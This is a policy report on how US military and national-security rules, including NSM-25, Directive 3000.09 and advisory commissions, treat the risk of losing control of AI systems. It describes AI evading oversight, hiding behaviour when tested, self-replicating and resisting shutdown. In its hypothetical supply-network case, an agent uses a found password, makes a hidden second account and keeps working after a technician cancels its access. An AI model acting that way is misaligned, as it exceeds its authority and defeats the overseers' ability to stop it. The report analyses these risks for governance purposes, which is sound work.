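The declaration is wider than Directive 3000.09 because it covers all military AI, including systems that are not weapons. It calls on endorsing states to test their systems throughout their working lives and train staff not to trust a machine's output too readily. If a system keeps learning after deployment, states should check that its critical safety features still work. They should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The wording on safeguards closely follows the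 Pentagon's "governable" principle, and NATO has a similar one.

A government that endorses the declaration therefore agrees that it should be able to switch off a misbehaving AI system, whether or not the system carries a weapon. This commitment addresses loss of control, but the declaration has no inspections, deadlines, or common test of whether a shutdown procedure works, so each government decides for itself whether it has done enough.

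The nuclear pledges are much narrower. In 2022, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. The February 2023 draft of the Political Declaration included one too, but the United States left it out of the November text. The Biden-Xi statement of 2024 covers only "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account of their meeting in Peru.

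The American promise of 2022 is broader than the joint statement with China because it also covers the steps that inform a decision. Suppose an AI system misread radar signals as an attack, and a president ordered a launch in response. A human would have made the decision, as Biden and Xi said a human should. The 2022 promise would also require a person to help prepare the report that the president relied on. Neither pledge requires anyone to check whether the system's reports are honest, which would matter if it had learned to conceal things from its operators.

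### A drone and an agent

In a hypothetical case, a commander sends an autonomous drone to destroy armoured vehicles within a ten-kilometre square for one hour. The drone's software misidentifies a tractor as an armoured vehicle, and the drone attacks it.

Directive 3000.09 applies at every stage. It requires the department to have tested the drone in realistic conditions, trained its operators and given them a clear way to deactivate it. The attack on the tractor is an unintended engagement, but nobody has lost control of the drone, because the operators can still call it back and it must stop when the hour is up. The commander may also have exercised appropriate judgement over the use of force, but that does not guarantee that the drone will recognise a tractor.

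Now suppose the same department gives a general-purpose AI agent an account on a supply network and tells it to install overdue software updates at one depot. One update depends on a server at another base. The agent finds an administrator's password in a shared file, logs in to that server without permission and creates a second account for itself to finish the job. A technician notices and cancels the first account, but the agent keeps working through the second.

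This is still short of loss of control by Bengio and colleagues' definition, since a competent technician could find the second account without great expense. But the agent has moved closer to it by exceeding its authority and continuing to work after someone tried to stop it. The agent has not used force, and no commander has failed to exercise judgement.

The directive does not apply to it. Officials excluded cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. Because of the cyberspace exclusion, the directive would also not apply to an agent that the department built to attack enemy networks.

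| Rule | Drone that attacks the tractor | Agent that exceeds its permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement over force (Directive 3000.09) | Applies | Does not apply, because there is no use of force |
| Duty to limit failures (Directive 3000.09) | Applies | Does not apply, because the agent is not a weapon system |
| "Governable" principle of 2020 | Applies | Applies, but sets no test or deadline |
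| Political Declaration | Applies, but is not binding | Applies to military systems, but is not binding |
| Nuclear pledges | Do not apply | Do not apply |

A newer Pentagon instruction covers part of the agent's work. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reported that since 8 September 2026 developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. These rules would matter if the agent had written the updates itself and submitted them for review, but they would not stop an agent from using a password it had found.

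The rules would be weaker still if a different organization ran the agent. In its criticism of the 2023 directive, the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic noted that the directive does not cover the CIA, and that the United States has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in areas such as law enforcement and border control. The Political Declaration covers military systems, so it does not apply to a commercial laboratory whose agent escapes from a test.

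### The case that the existing rules are enough

A defender of these rules could answer that the Pentagon's existing procedures for weapons are roughly what a government worried about runaway AI would want. Senior officials approve a system before anyone builds it and again before anyone uses it. Testers look for unexpected behaviour and test again after changes. Operators learn the system's limits and how to turn it off. On this view, the department can apply the same procedures to AI agents, and loss of control needs no separate treatment.

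In the joint article with Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's former chief responsible AI officer, read NSPM-11's standard as requiring systems that the government tests before deployment, monitors as they run and can cut off as soon as something goes wrong. He added that such a standard is only as good as the means of verifying that systems meet it.

For weapons like the drone, the defender's argument is strong. Software that recognises vehicles has no plan to preserve itself, and a munition eventually runs out of fuel. The directive's rules on training are also relevant to passive loss of control, since officers who understand where a system fails are less likely to approve its recommendations without reading them.

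The argument is weaker for general-purpose agents. The directive requires testers to check that a weapon works against "adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who change their methods, but not to consider that the system might recognise a test and behave better during it than afterwards. If an agent could do that, a good test result would be weak evidence of how it would behave on a real network. Experiments are needed to find out whether current agents would do so deliberately, and the approval process does not require such experiments.

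Deactivation poses a similar problem. A clear off switch is enough when operators know where the whole system is and the system cannot interfere with the switch. In the invented case, the technician's sensible procedure failed because the agent had a second account that nobody knew about. To cover such a case, the Pentagon would have to require testers to try shutting an agent down while it has a reason and the means to keep working. The 2023 directive does not require such a test, even for weapons.

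## What have other commissions and studies told the US government?

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require checking whether an AI system would resist a shutdown. The US government has still received advice about that danger, and in one case paid for it. Other advisers have urged Congress to build the most powerful AI possible before China does, without setting any conditions for controlling it.

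### Forecasts and threat lists

The National Intelligence Council writes long-range analysis for the Director of National Intelligence. Every four years since 1997, it has published *Global Trends*, a survey of the future timed for the start of a presidential term. The seventh edition, which looks ahead to 2040, came out in spring 2021. The analysts offered policymakers a range of possible futures to prepare for and said they were not making a specific prediction.

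The Intelligence Council's analysts wrote mostly about rivalry when they discussed technology. They predicted that states and other groups "will vie for leadership and dominance in science and technology", in a passage quoted in Security Management's *Intelligence Council Predicts Future Tensions Exacerbated by Climate Change, Technology, and Distrust*, and tied that race to the wider contest between the United States and China. But they also listed runaway AI in a short passage on existential risks, alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. They considered such events unlikely and hard to forecast, but thought governments would still benefit from identifying them early.

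The analysts went further than the National Security Commission on AI had a few weeks before, because "runaway AI" describes a system that acts on its own. They did not explain how a system might run away or what could stop it. They also could not propose a remedy, because the intelligence agencies may not recommend policy, as Diplomatic Courier's *Global Trends 2040* pointed out.

The agencies' annual threat assessment has a shorter horizon and focuses more on adversaries. In the 2025 edition, they judged that China had a national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. They also thought the Chinese military probably planned to use language models for deception and fake news. In both judgements, the threat is a rival state, with AI as its tool. The statute requires only that the assessment cover worldwide threats to US national security, so the agencies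 could list an AI system as a threat in its own right.

### A plan for keeping control

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the State Department commissioned Gladstone AI to study the security risks from what the company called "weaponized and misaligned AI", as quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*. Gladstone was a year-old company with a staff of four, and its work included briefing officials on AI safety, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*.

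Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) delivered *Defense in Depth* in February, and the firm made it public on 11 March. The report treated two dangers as central, weaponisation (a form of misuse) and loss of control, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*.

The firm spent more than a year on the plan and spoke to about 200 people, according to Claims Journal (2024). They included American, British and Canadian officials, staff at large cloud companies, AI safety organisations, and people at the leading AI laboratories, some of whom spoke informally. Such conversations are a good way to collect worries that employees would not put in print, but a poor way to measure how likely a disaster is, since outsiders cannot check what an unnamed employee said, and people who agree to talk to a firm working on AI safety may be more worried than their colleagues.

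The proposals come in a sequence:

1. Interim safeguards to stabilise the development of advanced AI, including export controls on the supply chain for it.
2. Basic regulatory oversight, and more expertise inside the government, built in the time that the first step gains.
3. A legal regime for developing and using AI in the United States, under a new regulatory agency.
4. An extension of that regime to other countries.

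The plan is named after a principle in security engineering that several overlapping controls protect better than one. For example, if a laboratory's own tests missed a dangerous ability in a model, a regulator's inspection might still catch it.

Export controls also appear in advice from people who mainly want to beat China, but for a different purpose. The 2021 commission wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead in computer chips and treated that lead as the goal. In Gladstone's plan, Harris and colleagues wanted to restrict the supply chain to buy time for regulation. If Congress restricted chips and then passed no law on AI safety, the 2021 commission would have got what it asked for on chips, while Gladstone's plan would have stalled at its first step.

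The plan's last step is a weak point. American regulators could slow American companies, but an international regime needs other countries to agree, and China has no obvious reason to accept rules that an American contractor designed. Starting with export controls partly addresses this problem, because they would slow Chinese developers while diplomats negotiated, provided the controls remain effective until the talks end.

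An early reader on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, read the summary of *AI Safety Action Plan*, skimmed the rest, and welcomed the plan as detailed and concrete. The reader also called the proposals very ambitious and noted that they extended to treaties for a new international agency.

The report's first page carries a notice that its contents "do not reflect the views" of the State Department or the US government. Congress has not created the proposed regulator. Gladstone may have had more influence through its briefings. In a press release for a later guide for Congress, the company quoted Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, who said that it had been instrumental in bringing the department's leaders up to speed on advanced AI. This is weak evidence because it comes from the company's own publicity, but it suggests that senior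 officials heard the argument.

### A plan for winning

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000, reports each year on how trade and economic relations with China affect US national security. In November 2024 its twelve members unanimously approved USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which makes 32 recommendations. The first of the ten they considered most important was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Manhattan Project was the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War.

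The commissioners defined AGI inconsistently. They first wrote that AGI systems are "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, and then that these systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people would meet the first part of the definition but not the second, which is close to what researchers call superintelligence.

The second half also implies something the commissioners did not say. A system better than the best people at every task would be better than them at hiding its actions, finding gaps in computer security and planning over long periods. Bengio and colleagues list these abilities under the first of their three conditions for active loss of control. The commissioners were therefore asking Congress to pay for a system that would meet that condition by definition. Whether it would have the propensity and opportunity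 to use those abilities against its operators would remain an open question.

They proposed that Congress authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also proposed that Congress direct the secretary of defence to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority for government orders. Companies must fill DX orders before any others, so a manufacturer with one transformer in stock might have to send it to an AI data centre while a hospital waited. Neither proposal involves testing the AI system, monitoring it or planning how to switch it off.

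The evidence for a race to AGI is weaker than the recommendation implies. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that supports the recommendation, found that the United States led in advanced chips, computing power and AI models, and that China was having "mixed success". The chapter's key findings on AI do not mention a Chinese AGI project. They describe a 2017 Chinese plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and a newer initiative to spread the technology through ordinary industry. Both are good evidence that China competes in AI, but much weaker evidence that it is racing to build AGI.

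The commissioners also listed the inefficiencies of "state-directed" innovation among China's handicaps, and cited China's atomic bomb project as an early example of its technological nationalism. They would presumably say that an American programme would differ by leaving the work to private companies. Michael Kuiken, who proposed the programme to his fellow commissioners, made roughly this point in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), saying that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme had both relied on contracts with industry.

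The interviewer then asked how the commissioners had factored in the concern that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken answered that he would "rather have the United States government with this capability" than the Chinese government. He added that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that people would have to confront them, but most of his answer was about which government should own AGI rather than whether anyone could control it. When asked about regulation, Randall Schriver, then the vice chair, said he would be more concerned if Americans were complacent "as China surged ahead".

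When the commissioners worried about control of machines, they meant control by Beijing. The same chapter asks Congress to consider restricting imports from Chinese-controlled companies of advanced humanoid robots and of electricity grid equipment that a supplier can service remotely.

Kuiken said the commissioners had largely left the programme's design to the executive branch. In February 2025, he and Schriver were still circulating the report among lawmakers and officials, and Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up later.

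AI took up less room in the commission's next annual report, USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025). None of the commission's six hearings that year had AI as the subject of its title, and the report's introduction mentions AI, together with quantum computing, as a technology that could speed up China's military and intelligence work. The report's main technological proposal was a national effort on quantum technology. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes the commissioners as writing that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI "will control the encryption of the digital economy".

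The 2024 definition of AGI reappeared in March 2026 in a glossary box in USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff research paper whose argument is about a different kind of lead. *Two Loops* argues that Chinese companies publish AI models that anyone can download and that need less computing power to use, so Chinese factories can adopt them widely and collect industrial data even if export controls keep the best chips out of the country.

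On 18 November 2026 the commission published its latest report, with Schriver now chair and Kuiken vice chair. It made 30 recommendations, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Mandarin news story whose headline put AI, chips and data security first. The AI chapter listed in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) is titled "China's Bid to Control the AI Stack from Wafer to Weights". The stack is everything that AI depends on, from silicon to the finished model, and "China" here means the Chinese state.

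Press accounts of the report had the same emphasis. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) described the Chinese military's attempts to get round export controls and Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* quoted a passage on "AI-enhanced influence campaigns" against the American public. Both accounts describe competition or misuse in which a foreign government controls the technology.

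### Planning for both dangers

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organisation that has worked for the Pentagon since the 1940s, put competition and loss of control in one framework in a paper of February 2025. The next month Mitre presented it to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, began by asking what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million of the world's best programmers. He then set out five problems:

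1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon, such as a cyber attack that disables the victim's means of cyber retaliation.
2. Systemic shifts. AGI might change the balance of power more slowly, in favour of the countries that adopt it best, whoever invented it.
3. Empowered nonexperts. AGI might coach people without training through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
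4. Artificial entities. AGI might act with enough independence to count as an actor on the world stage.
5. Instability. The race for AGI might itself lead to war.

The fourth is loss of control in the AI safety sense, where the machine itself is the threat. Mitre imagined an AGI, possibly misaligned, that breaks out of its confinement and operates across the internet. In the extreme case, pursuing its objectives would give it a reason "to resist being turned off". Mitre explained that a system is less likely to achieve almost any goal after it is shut down, so it could have a reason to avoid shutdown without hating people. For this point he cited 2023 Senate testimony by Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*.

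The fifth problem departs from the competition frame in another way, because the danger is the race itself rather than losing it. Mitre argued that governments would act on their beliefs about a rival's progress as well as on the facts. A false report that China was weeks from a wonder weapon could provoke an American attack, and a similar report about the United States could provoke a Chinese one.

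In a June 2025 talk, summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could worsen another. For instance, a government that hurried to get a wonder weapon first would have less time to check whether the system was misaligned, while one that paused to check might fall behind. The USCC's recommendation contains no such trade-off because it deals with only one of the dangers.

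Mitre's practical advice treated the items on his list less evenly than the list itself did. In the video version of his testimony, he said officials should understand the state of the technology, look for military uses, including "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", and prepare for contingencies. His two examples of contingencies were loss of control and a Chinese technological surprise. He did not say which agency should write the plan. The Washington Times (2025) opened its story with wonder weapons.

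RAND then tested the contingency in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) described four runs in which participants played the president's most senior national security officials and had to recommend a response. In March 2026, Predd, Baker and colleagues argued in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that people will gain the benefits of AI only if they "retain meaningful agency" alongside it, which requires enough stability between rival powers. On that view, a government has to work on control while it is still competing with rivals.

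### Why only some advisers raised it

Timing explains little of the difference. The intelligence analysts mentioned runaway AI in 2021, but the USCC left control out of its AGI recommendation in late 2024, eight months after Gladstone published a plan that addressed it. Doubt about the technology cannot explain the omission either, because the commissioners' definition of AGI was more demanding than Mitre's, which required human-level ability or better across "a wide variety" of tasks.

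The advisers who raised loss of control did not have much better evidence than those who didn't. Gladstone relied heavily on interviews, and Mitre cited Bengio's testimony. The USCC heard 59 witnesses in 2024 and could have called the same experts.

The dangers each report identified depended largely on its mandate. The State Department asked about misaligned AI, and the report it received addressed that risk. Congress told the USCC to study China, and the commissioners identified a danger there. Mitre and Predd asked how AGI would affect national security, so their list could include dangers that don't come from a foreign government.

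A mandate does not fully determine what a report recommends, though. No law required the USCC to propose an AGI programme, and when it did, the commissioners could have added a requirement to test whether the system obeys its operators. The choice of authors probably explains some of what the mandate does not, but the two are hard to separate because whoever orders a study usually picks its authors. The State Department hired a firm that specialised in AI safety, while congressional leaders appoint the USCC's members to study China.

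AI safety specialists are not the only people who raise the subject. RAND, one of the Pentagon's oldest advisers, has also done so, and Mitre described a machine that resists being turned off to members of the Senate committee that drafts the annual defence bill.

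## Where does loss of control appear in the 2024 US memorandum, NSM-25?

The phrase "loss of control" does not occur in the public text of NSM-25, which President Biden signed on 24 October 2024. He came closest to the subject in section 3.3, where he told one small office in the Commerce Department to test whether new commercial models could do harm by acting on their own. Companies could refuse the tests, and he did not require any agency to plan for a system that its operators could not stop. Biden could give orders, unlike Gladstone, which had delivered its plan for keeping control of advanced AI eight months earlier, and the USCC, which urged Congress to race for AGI a few weeks later. Both could only make recommendations.

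### The fear of falling behind

Executive Order 14110, Biden's general order on AI from October 2023, required the memorandum. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opens with sections on policy and objectives. Long sections follow on the American AI industry and the government's own use of AI, then shorter ones on diplomacy, reporting and definitions.

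NSM-25 begins by recalling that American security agencies sought "a decisive edge" in earlier eras by pioneering radar, satellite navigation and nuclear propulsion. It warns that without "responsible speed", the government risks "losing ground to strategic competitors", which would harm national security and erode human rights and democratic norms abroad. Section 3 adds that competitors are "working hard to catch up" and might soon spend more than American developers could match without government help.

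Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston, in CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, wrote that most of the memorandum is about outcompeting China, although the drafters never named it. Officials told them that early Cold War strategy papers had inspired the memorandum. One of these, NSC-68 of 1950, recommended a massive build-up of nuclear and conventional arms. Allen and Goldston called the analogy imperfect, since Biden was not proposing an arms build-up.

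NSM-25 treats safety as part of keeping the American lead in AI. It warns that the government could lose ground by failing to use AI or by failing to make American AI safe, secure and trustworthy. Section 3.3 likewise calls tests essential to "preserving United States AI leadership". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained in a speech on the day of the release that "uncertainty breeds caution", so officials who lack confidence in a system will be slower to adopt it.

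Sullivan's argument gives agencies a good reason to fix unreliable systems, because users notice mistakes and stop trusting the product. It gives agencies less reason to look for a system that hides its behaviour. If an agent did its assigned work well and concealed whatever else it did, its users would have no doubts and would adopt it quickly.

The memorandum has three objectives:

1. The United States must lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
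2. The government must harness powerful AI, with appropriate safeguards, for national security.
3. The government must keep building a stable and responsible framework for international AI governance.

NSM-25 says the United States should judge its success by its part in developing effective global norms as well as by its lead, which goes further than the 2021 commission's plan for winning. None of the memorandum's objectives mentions keeping control of AI systems, though the first includes a duty to "rigorously assess and help mitigate" the risks they could pose.

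Section 1 of NSM-25 warns that where agencies or companies protect AI poorly, harm could follow "even without malicious intent". Scharre, who annotated the memorandum with colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought this line significant because so much of the text is about the risk of falling behind. The line plainly covers accidents. It could also cover loss of control, but it doesn't specify who or what would cause the harm, so a reader cannot tell whether the drafters meant a malfunction or a system that resists correction.

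### What Biden ordered officials to test

Section 3.3 deals with risks from AI systems, "including those stemming from deliberate misuse and accidents". Biden gave the main job to the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AISI was to be the companies' primary point of contact and to build a lasting ability to test frontier models before release. It was to assess risks related to cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, "system autonomy" and other areas as appropriate.

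NSM-25 did not define "system autonomy". A page later, it gave a more specific order: within 180 days, and if companies cooperated, AISI was to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their public release. The tests had to assess whether the models could help with cyber attacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities".

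In the first of these two phrases about autonomy, the model itself does the harmful thing, which is what the first test in this report looks for. But the phrase has two readings. A thief might tell a model to empty a bank's accounts, and the model might plan and carry out the robbery without further help. That would be misuse of a very capable tool. Or a model might break into the bank without being asked, in which case any malice would be its own. The memorandum does not specify which reading applies, so a tester could satisfy the order by studying only misuse.

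The second phrase is about containment as well as speed. If a model can train and release other dangerous models, switching it off no longer ends the problem, which is also why AI safety researchers worry about this ability.

Both phrases concern what a model is able to do. They cover part of capability, which Bengio and colleagues treat as the first condition for active loss of control, but not propensity. To learn about propensity, a tester would have to give a model a reason to disobey and an apparent chance to do so unobserved, then watch what happened. Biden's order allowed AISI to add "other risks" that it identified, so its staff could have run such experiments but were not instructed to.

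A separate order required AISI to issue written guidance for developers, also within 180 days. The drafters named five topics: how to measure abilities relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, how to address societal risks such as people using models to harass or impersonate others, how to prevent malicious or improper use, how to check that safeguards work, and how to manage risk from early development to release. They did not list autonomy, though they had included it in the testing order just above. The list was open-ended, and a developer could apply the last two topics to a model that evades oversight, but an official short of time would probably start with the listed topics.

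Biden also ordered classified testing, for which he assigned different dangers to agencies with relevant expertise. The table lists these orders beside the ones on autonomy, with dates counted from 24 October 2024.

| Danger | Wording in NSM-25 | Responsible agency | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models acting alone | "system autonomy" | AISI | None; a lasting capability |
| Models acting alone | "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" | AISI | 22 April 2025, for tests of at least two models |
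| Models building other dangerous models | "automate development and deployment of other models" | AISI | The same tests |
| Cyber attacks | "offensive cyber threats" | National Security Agency (NSA) | 21 February 2025, for a classified testing capability |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | "nuclear and radiological risks" | Department of Energy | 22 April 2025, for first evaluations |
| Chemical and biological weapons | "deliberate chemical and biological threats" | Energy, Homeland Security and AISI | 22 May 2025, for a plan of classified tests |
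| Staff trusting AI too much | "overreliance on AI systems" | Each agency, for its own staff | 22 April 2025, for departmental guidance |

NSM-25 did not require any agency to run classified tests of autonomy. It described the classified work mostly as a defence against people who might misuse AI. The NSA was to find out how far AI systems could speed up cyber attacks "if misused", and the chemical and biological tests concerned "deliberate" threats. Caleb Withers of CNAS supported classified testing on similar grounds, arguing that it was needed to understand the full risk from frontier models in the hands of American adversaries.

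The division is less complete than the table suggests. An AI agent trying to escape its operators would need to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, so the NSA's tests would measure one of the abilities it needed. AISI also had 180 days to develop or recommend ways of measuring general abilities such as reasoning and writing code. Commenting on that order, Withers wrote that current models struggled to keep working towards a goal over long periods, and that progress on this could be transformative for uses such as autonomous hacking. Bengio and colleagues also connect long-range planning, among other abilities, with undermining control.

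Biden told eight agencies, including the Pentagon and the NSA, to prioritise research on AI safety. He suggested interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. The order has no deadline and applies only "as appropriate", but it may be more useful against loss of control than some of the orders with deadlines, because good interpretability tools might expose a model that behaved well only because it was being watched.

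NSM-25 also excluded evaluating AI for the government's own national security use from AISI's responsibilities. The agencies that wanted to use a system had to evaluate it themselves, under rules discussed below. AISI had orders to study autonomy, but it therefore had no say in whether an intelligence agency's new AI agent was safe to connect to a classified network, though it could share what it had learned about the underlying model.

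### Two definitions that reach further

The definitions in section 7 are broader than the orders. "AI safety" there means the ways people reduce harm from "the malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents, and unintended behavior of AI models", and from the systems and uses built around them. The definition lists unintended behaviour separately from accidents and failures, so it can cover a model that works exactly as trained but does something its developers did not want, such as an agent disabling its own monitoring or a chatbot giving a rude answer.

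The research orders rely on this definition, so the eight agencies could properly have spent their safety budgets on runaway systems, or entirely on chatbots that are rude to users. Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024), in *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development*, noticed a larger gap. The drafters used "AI trustworthiness" throughout without defining it, which lets each agency set its own minimum standard.

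The second definition comes from Executive Order 14110, because the drafters adopted all the definitions in section 3 of that order. The order, as the Federal Register (2023) printed it, defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose model that performs very well, or that somebody could easily modify to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of how a model could do so:

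- making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyber attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software weaknesses
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The third example is the closest Biden's lawyers came to defining loss of control, but it doesn't specify who evades human control. In the first two examples, a person uses the model to do harm. Read the same way, the third would describe, for example, a fraudster using an AI system to hide his actions from regulators. The more natural reading is that the model deceives the people in charge of it, because "human control" usually contrasts with control by a machine. Under either reading, the text describes only evasion, without the requirement in Bengio and colleagues' definition that recovery be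 difficult. CNAS (2023) treated evasion as one of three national security risks in the US definition, alongside weapons and cyber attacks.

In the 2023 order, Biden also told the commerce secretary to require companies developing such models to report certain safety results to the government. Until NIST issued standards, these included the results of any tests the company had run on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". A model that copies itself to other computers is a standard example of how control could be lost. Companies had to report these results, whereas the testing Biden ordered a year later in NSM-25 was voluntary.

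Companies had to report on self-replication only if they had tested for it. Until officials set better criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

Trump rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. NSM-25 stayed in force, and the definitions it took from the order probably kept their meaning, since a memorandum can refer to a text that is no longer in force. The duty to report on self-replication ended with the order.

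### The rules for the government's own AI

In section 4.2, Biden told agency heads to monitor, assess and reduce nine kinds of risk "directly tied to their agency's development and use of AI". These are physical danger, harm to privacy, discrimination, lack of transparency, lack of accountability, operators who do not understand a system, leaks of training data, poor performance, and deliberate manipulation by foreign states or other malicious actors.

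Some items in this list describe what AI systems themselves might do. They "may reveal" their training data, or "exhibit poor performance" when agencies use them outside the purpose they were trained for. These are faults of a tool that is insecure or wrong for the task. The list comes closer to passive loss of control where NSM-25 warns that operators who don't understand a system might be less able to exercise human judgement, and that poorly trained staff could rely on AI too heavily.

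The detailed rules are in a companion document published the same day, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Allen and Goldston explained that officials kept the two separate partly to make the framework easier to amend. The framework applies when an agency uses AI as part of a national security system, which broadly means the government's military, intelligence and classified networks.

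The framework prohibits nine uses of AI. Five of the bans stop agencies from using it to track people for exercising their rights, suppress their speech, discriminate against them, read their emotions without good reason, or infer their religion or politics from their faces and other biometric data. Agencies also may not let AI make final decisions on immigration status, or circulate intelligence that rests solely on AI output without a clear warning. They may not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight, and they may not remove humans from steps critical to the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons.

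All nine bans cover using AI "with the intent or purpose" of committing a forbidden act. That wording suits surveillance and discrimination, which officials decide to do, but it doesn't cover a system that acts in ways no official intended.

The framework's next list is of "high-impact" uses, which agencies may pursue only with extra safeguards. One is malicious software that lets AI write or rewrite code "automatically and without human oversight" in a way that risks unintended operation, or that lets it "spread autonomously". Such a cyber weapon could escape the control of the agency that built it. The framework therefore covers a danger left out of the Pentagon's older directive on autonomous weapons, which excludes cyberspace capabilities.

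Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to do the following, among other things:

- assess its benefits and risks, and document how it might fail
- test it in a realistic setting, with an independent evaluation where practicable
- train its operators and guard against their relying on it too much
- assign human responsibility for its decisions, and keep monitoring it

If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not to use the system. These rules are sensible, and the monitoring could catch a misbehaving agent early. Like the Pentagon's directive on weapons, they do not require an agency to check whether a system behaves differently when it appears to be under test. They also do not require the agency to check that it can shut a system down, which is a serious gap for self-spreading malware.

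Every covered agency had to have a chief AI officer, who could waive any of the safeguards for up to a year at a time. According to the Executive Office of the President, the officer had to find in writing that following the rule would increase other risks, such as those to safety or privacy, unacceptably obstruct critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer then had three days to tell the department head and the president's national security adviser. Allen and Goldston thought the procedure contained real checks against overuse but also gave these officers considerable new power.

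The American Civil Liberties Union complained that agencies were "left to police themselves", as Parrish and colleagues reported. The group was worried about secret surveillance, but its objection applies equally to runaway systems. An agency that wanted a self-spreading cyber weapon would carry out the risk assessment, appoint the reviewer and grant any waiver itself. Agencies also had to decide for themselves whether an unlisted use was high-impact. The hypothetical supply-network agent described earlier in this report, which found a password and gave itself a second account, might never have been added to the list, because installing software updates looks like routine maintenance.

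The framework did not apply to most research or to the controlled tests that agencies ran to satisfy its testing rule. Exempting tests makes sense if the danger begins when an agency deploys a system, but less sense if the system might escape during testing.

### Voluntary tests and an overstretched office

If AISI had found in March 2025 that an unreleased model could copy itself to outside servers and hide the copies, its staff would have told the developer and the national security adviser under NSM-25. They could also have recommended changes, but the company could still have released the model.

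The Future of Life Institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI. In its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), Hamza Chaudhry praised the memorandum and its support for AISI, but called on the government to move "from voluntary commitments toward compulsory requirements". He also cautioned against "a purely competitive approach" and wanted the United States to work with its strategic competitors as well as its allies. Biden had partly met this second request by ordering a State Department strategy that had to include guidance on engaging with competitors.

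NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* had already announced voluntary agreements that would let AISI see major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The companies had agreed within months, whereas a legal mandate would probably have needed Congress. But the arrangement depended on their goodwill, and a developer with a worrying model would have had the strongest reason to withdraw.

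Money and staff were a more immediate problem. Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, counted eight deliverables for which AISI had full or partial responsibility within a year. He wrote that the institute had no significant funding or staff, and that the division of labour between it and agencies such as the NSA was unclear. His colleague Hanna Dohmen saw competition with China behind the whole memorandum. Another colleague, Sam Bresnick, thought the Chinese military might automate its decisions to get round its slow, centralised command. Depending too much on such tools would be close to passive loss of control, and he warned that it carried risks for both China and its adversaries.

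Biden signed the memorandum 88 days before he left office, and every testing deadline in the table fell after his departure. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS noted that any deadline after 20 January 2025 would depend on whether the next administration chose to take it up.

AISI began testing before Biden signed the memorandum. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes how AISI and its British counterpart tested the model, which came out on 22 October 2024, two days before the signing. The two institutes assessed biological, cyber, software and safety capabilities, as MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported when the findings appeared that November.

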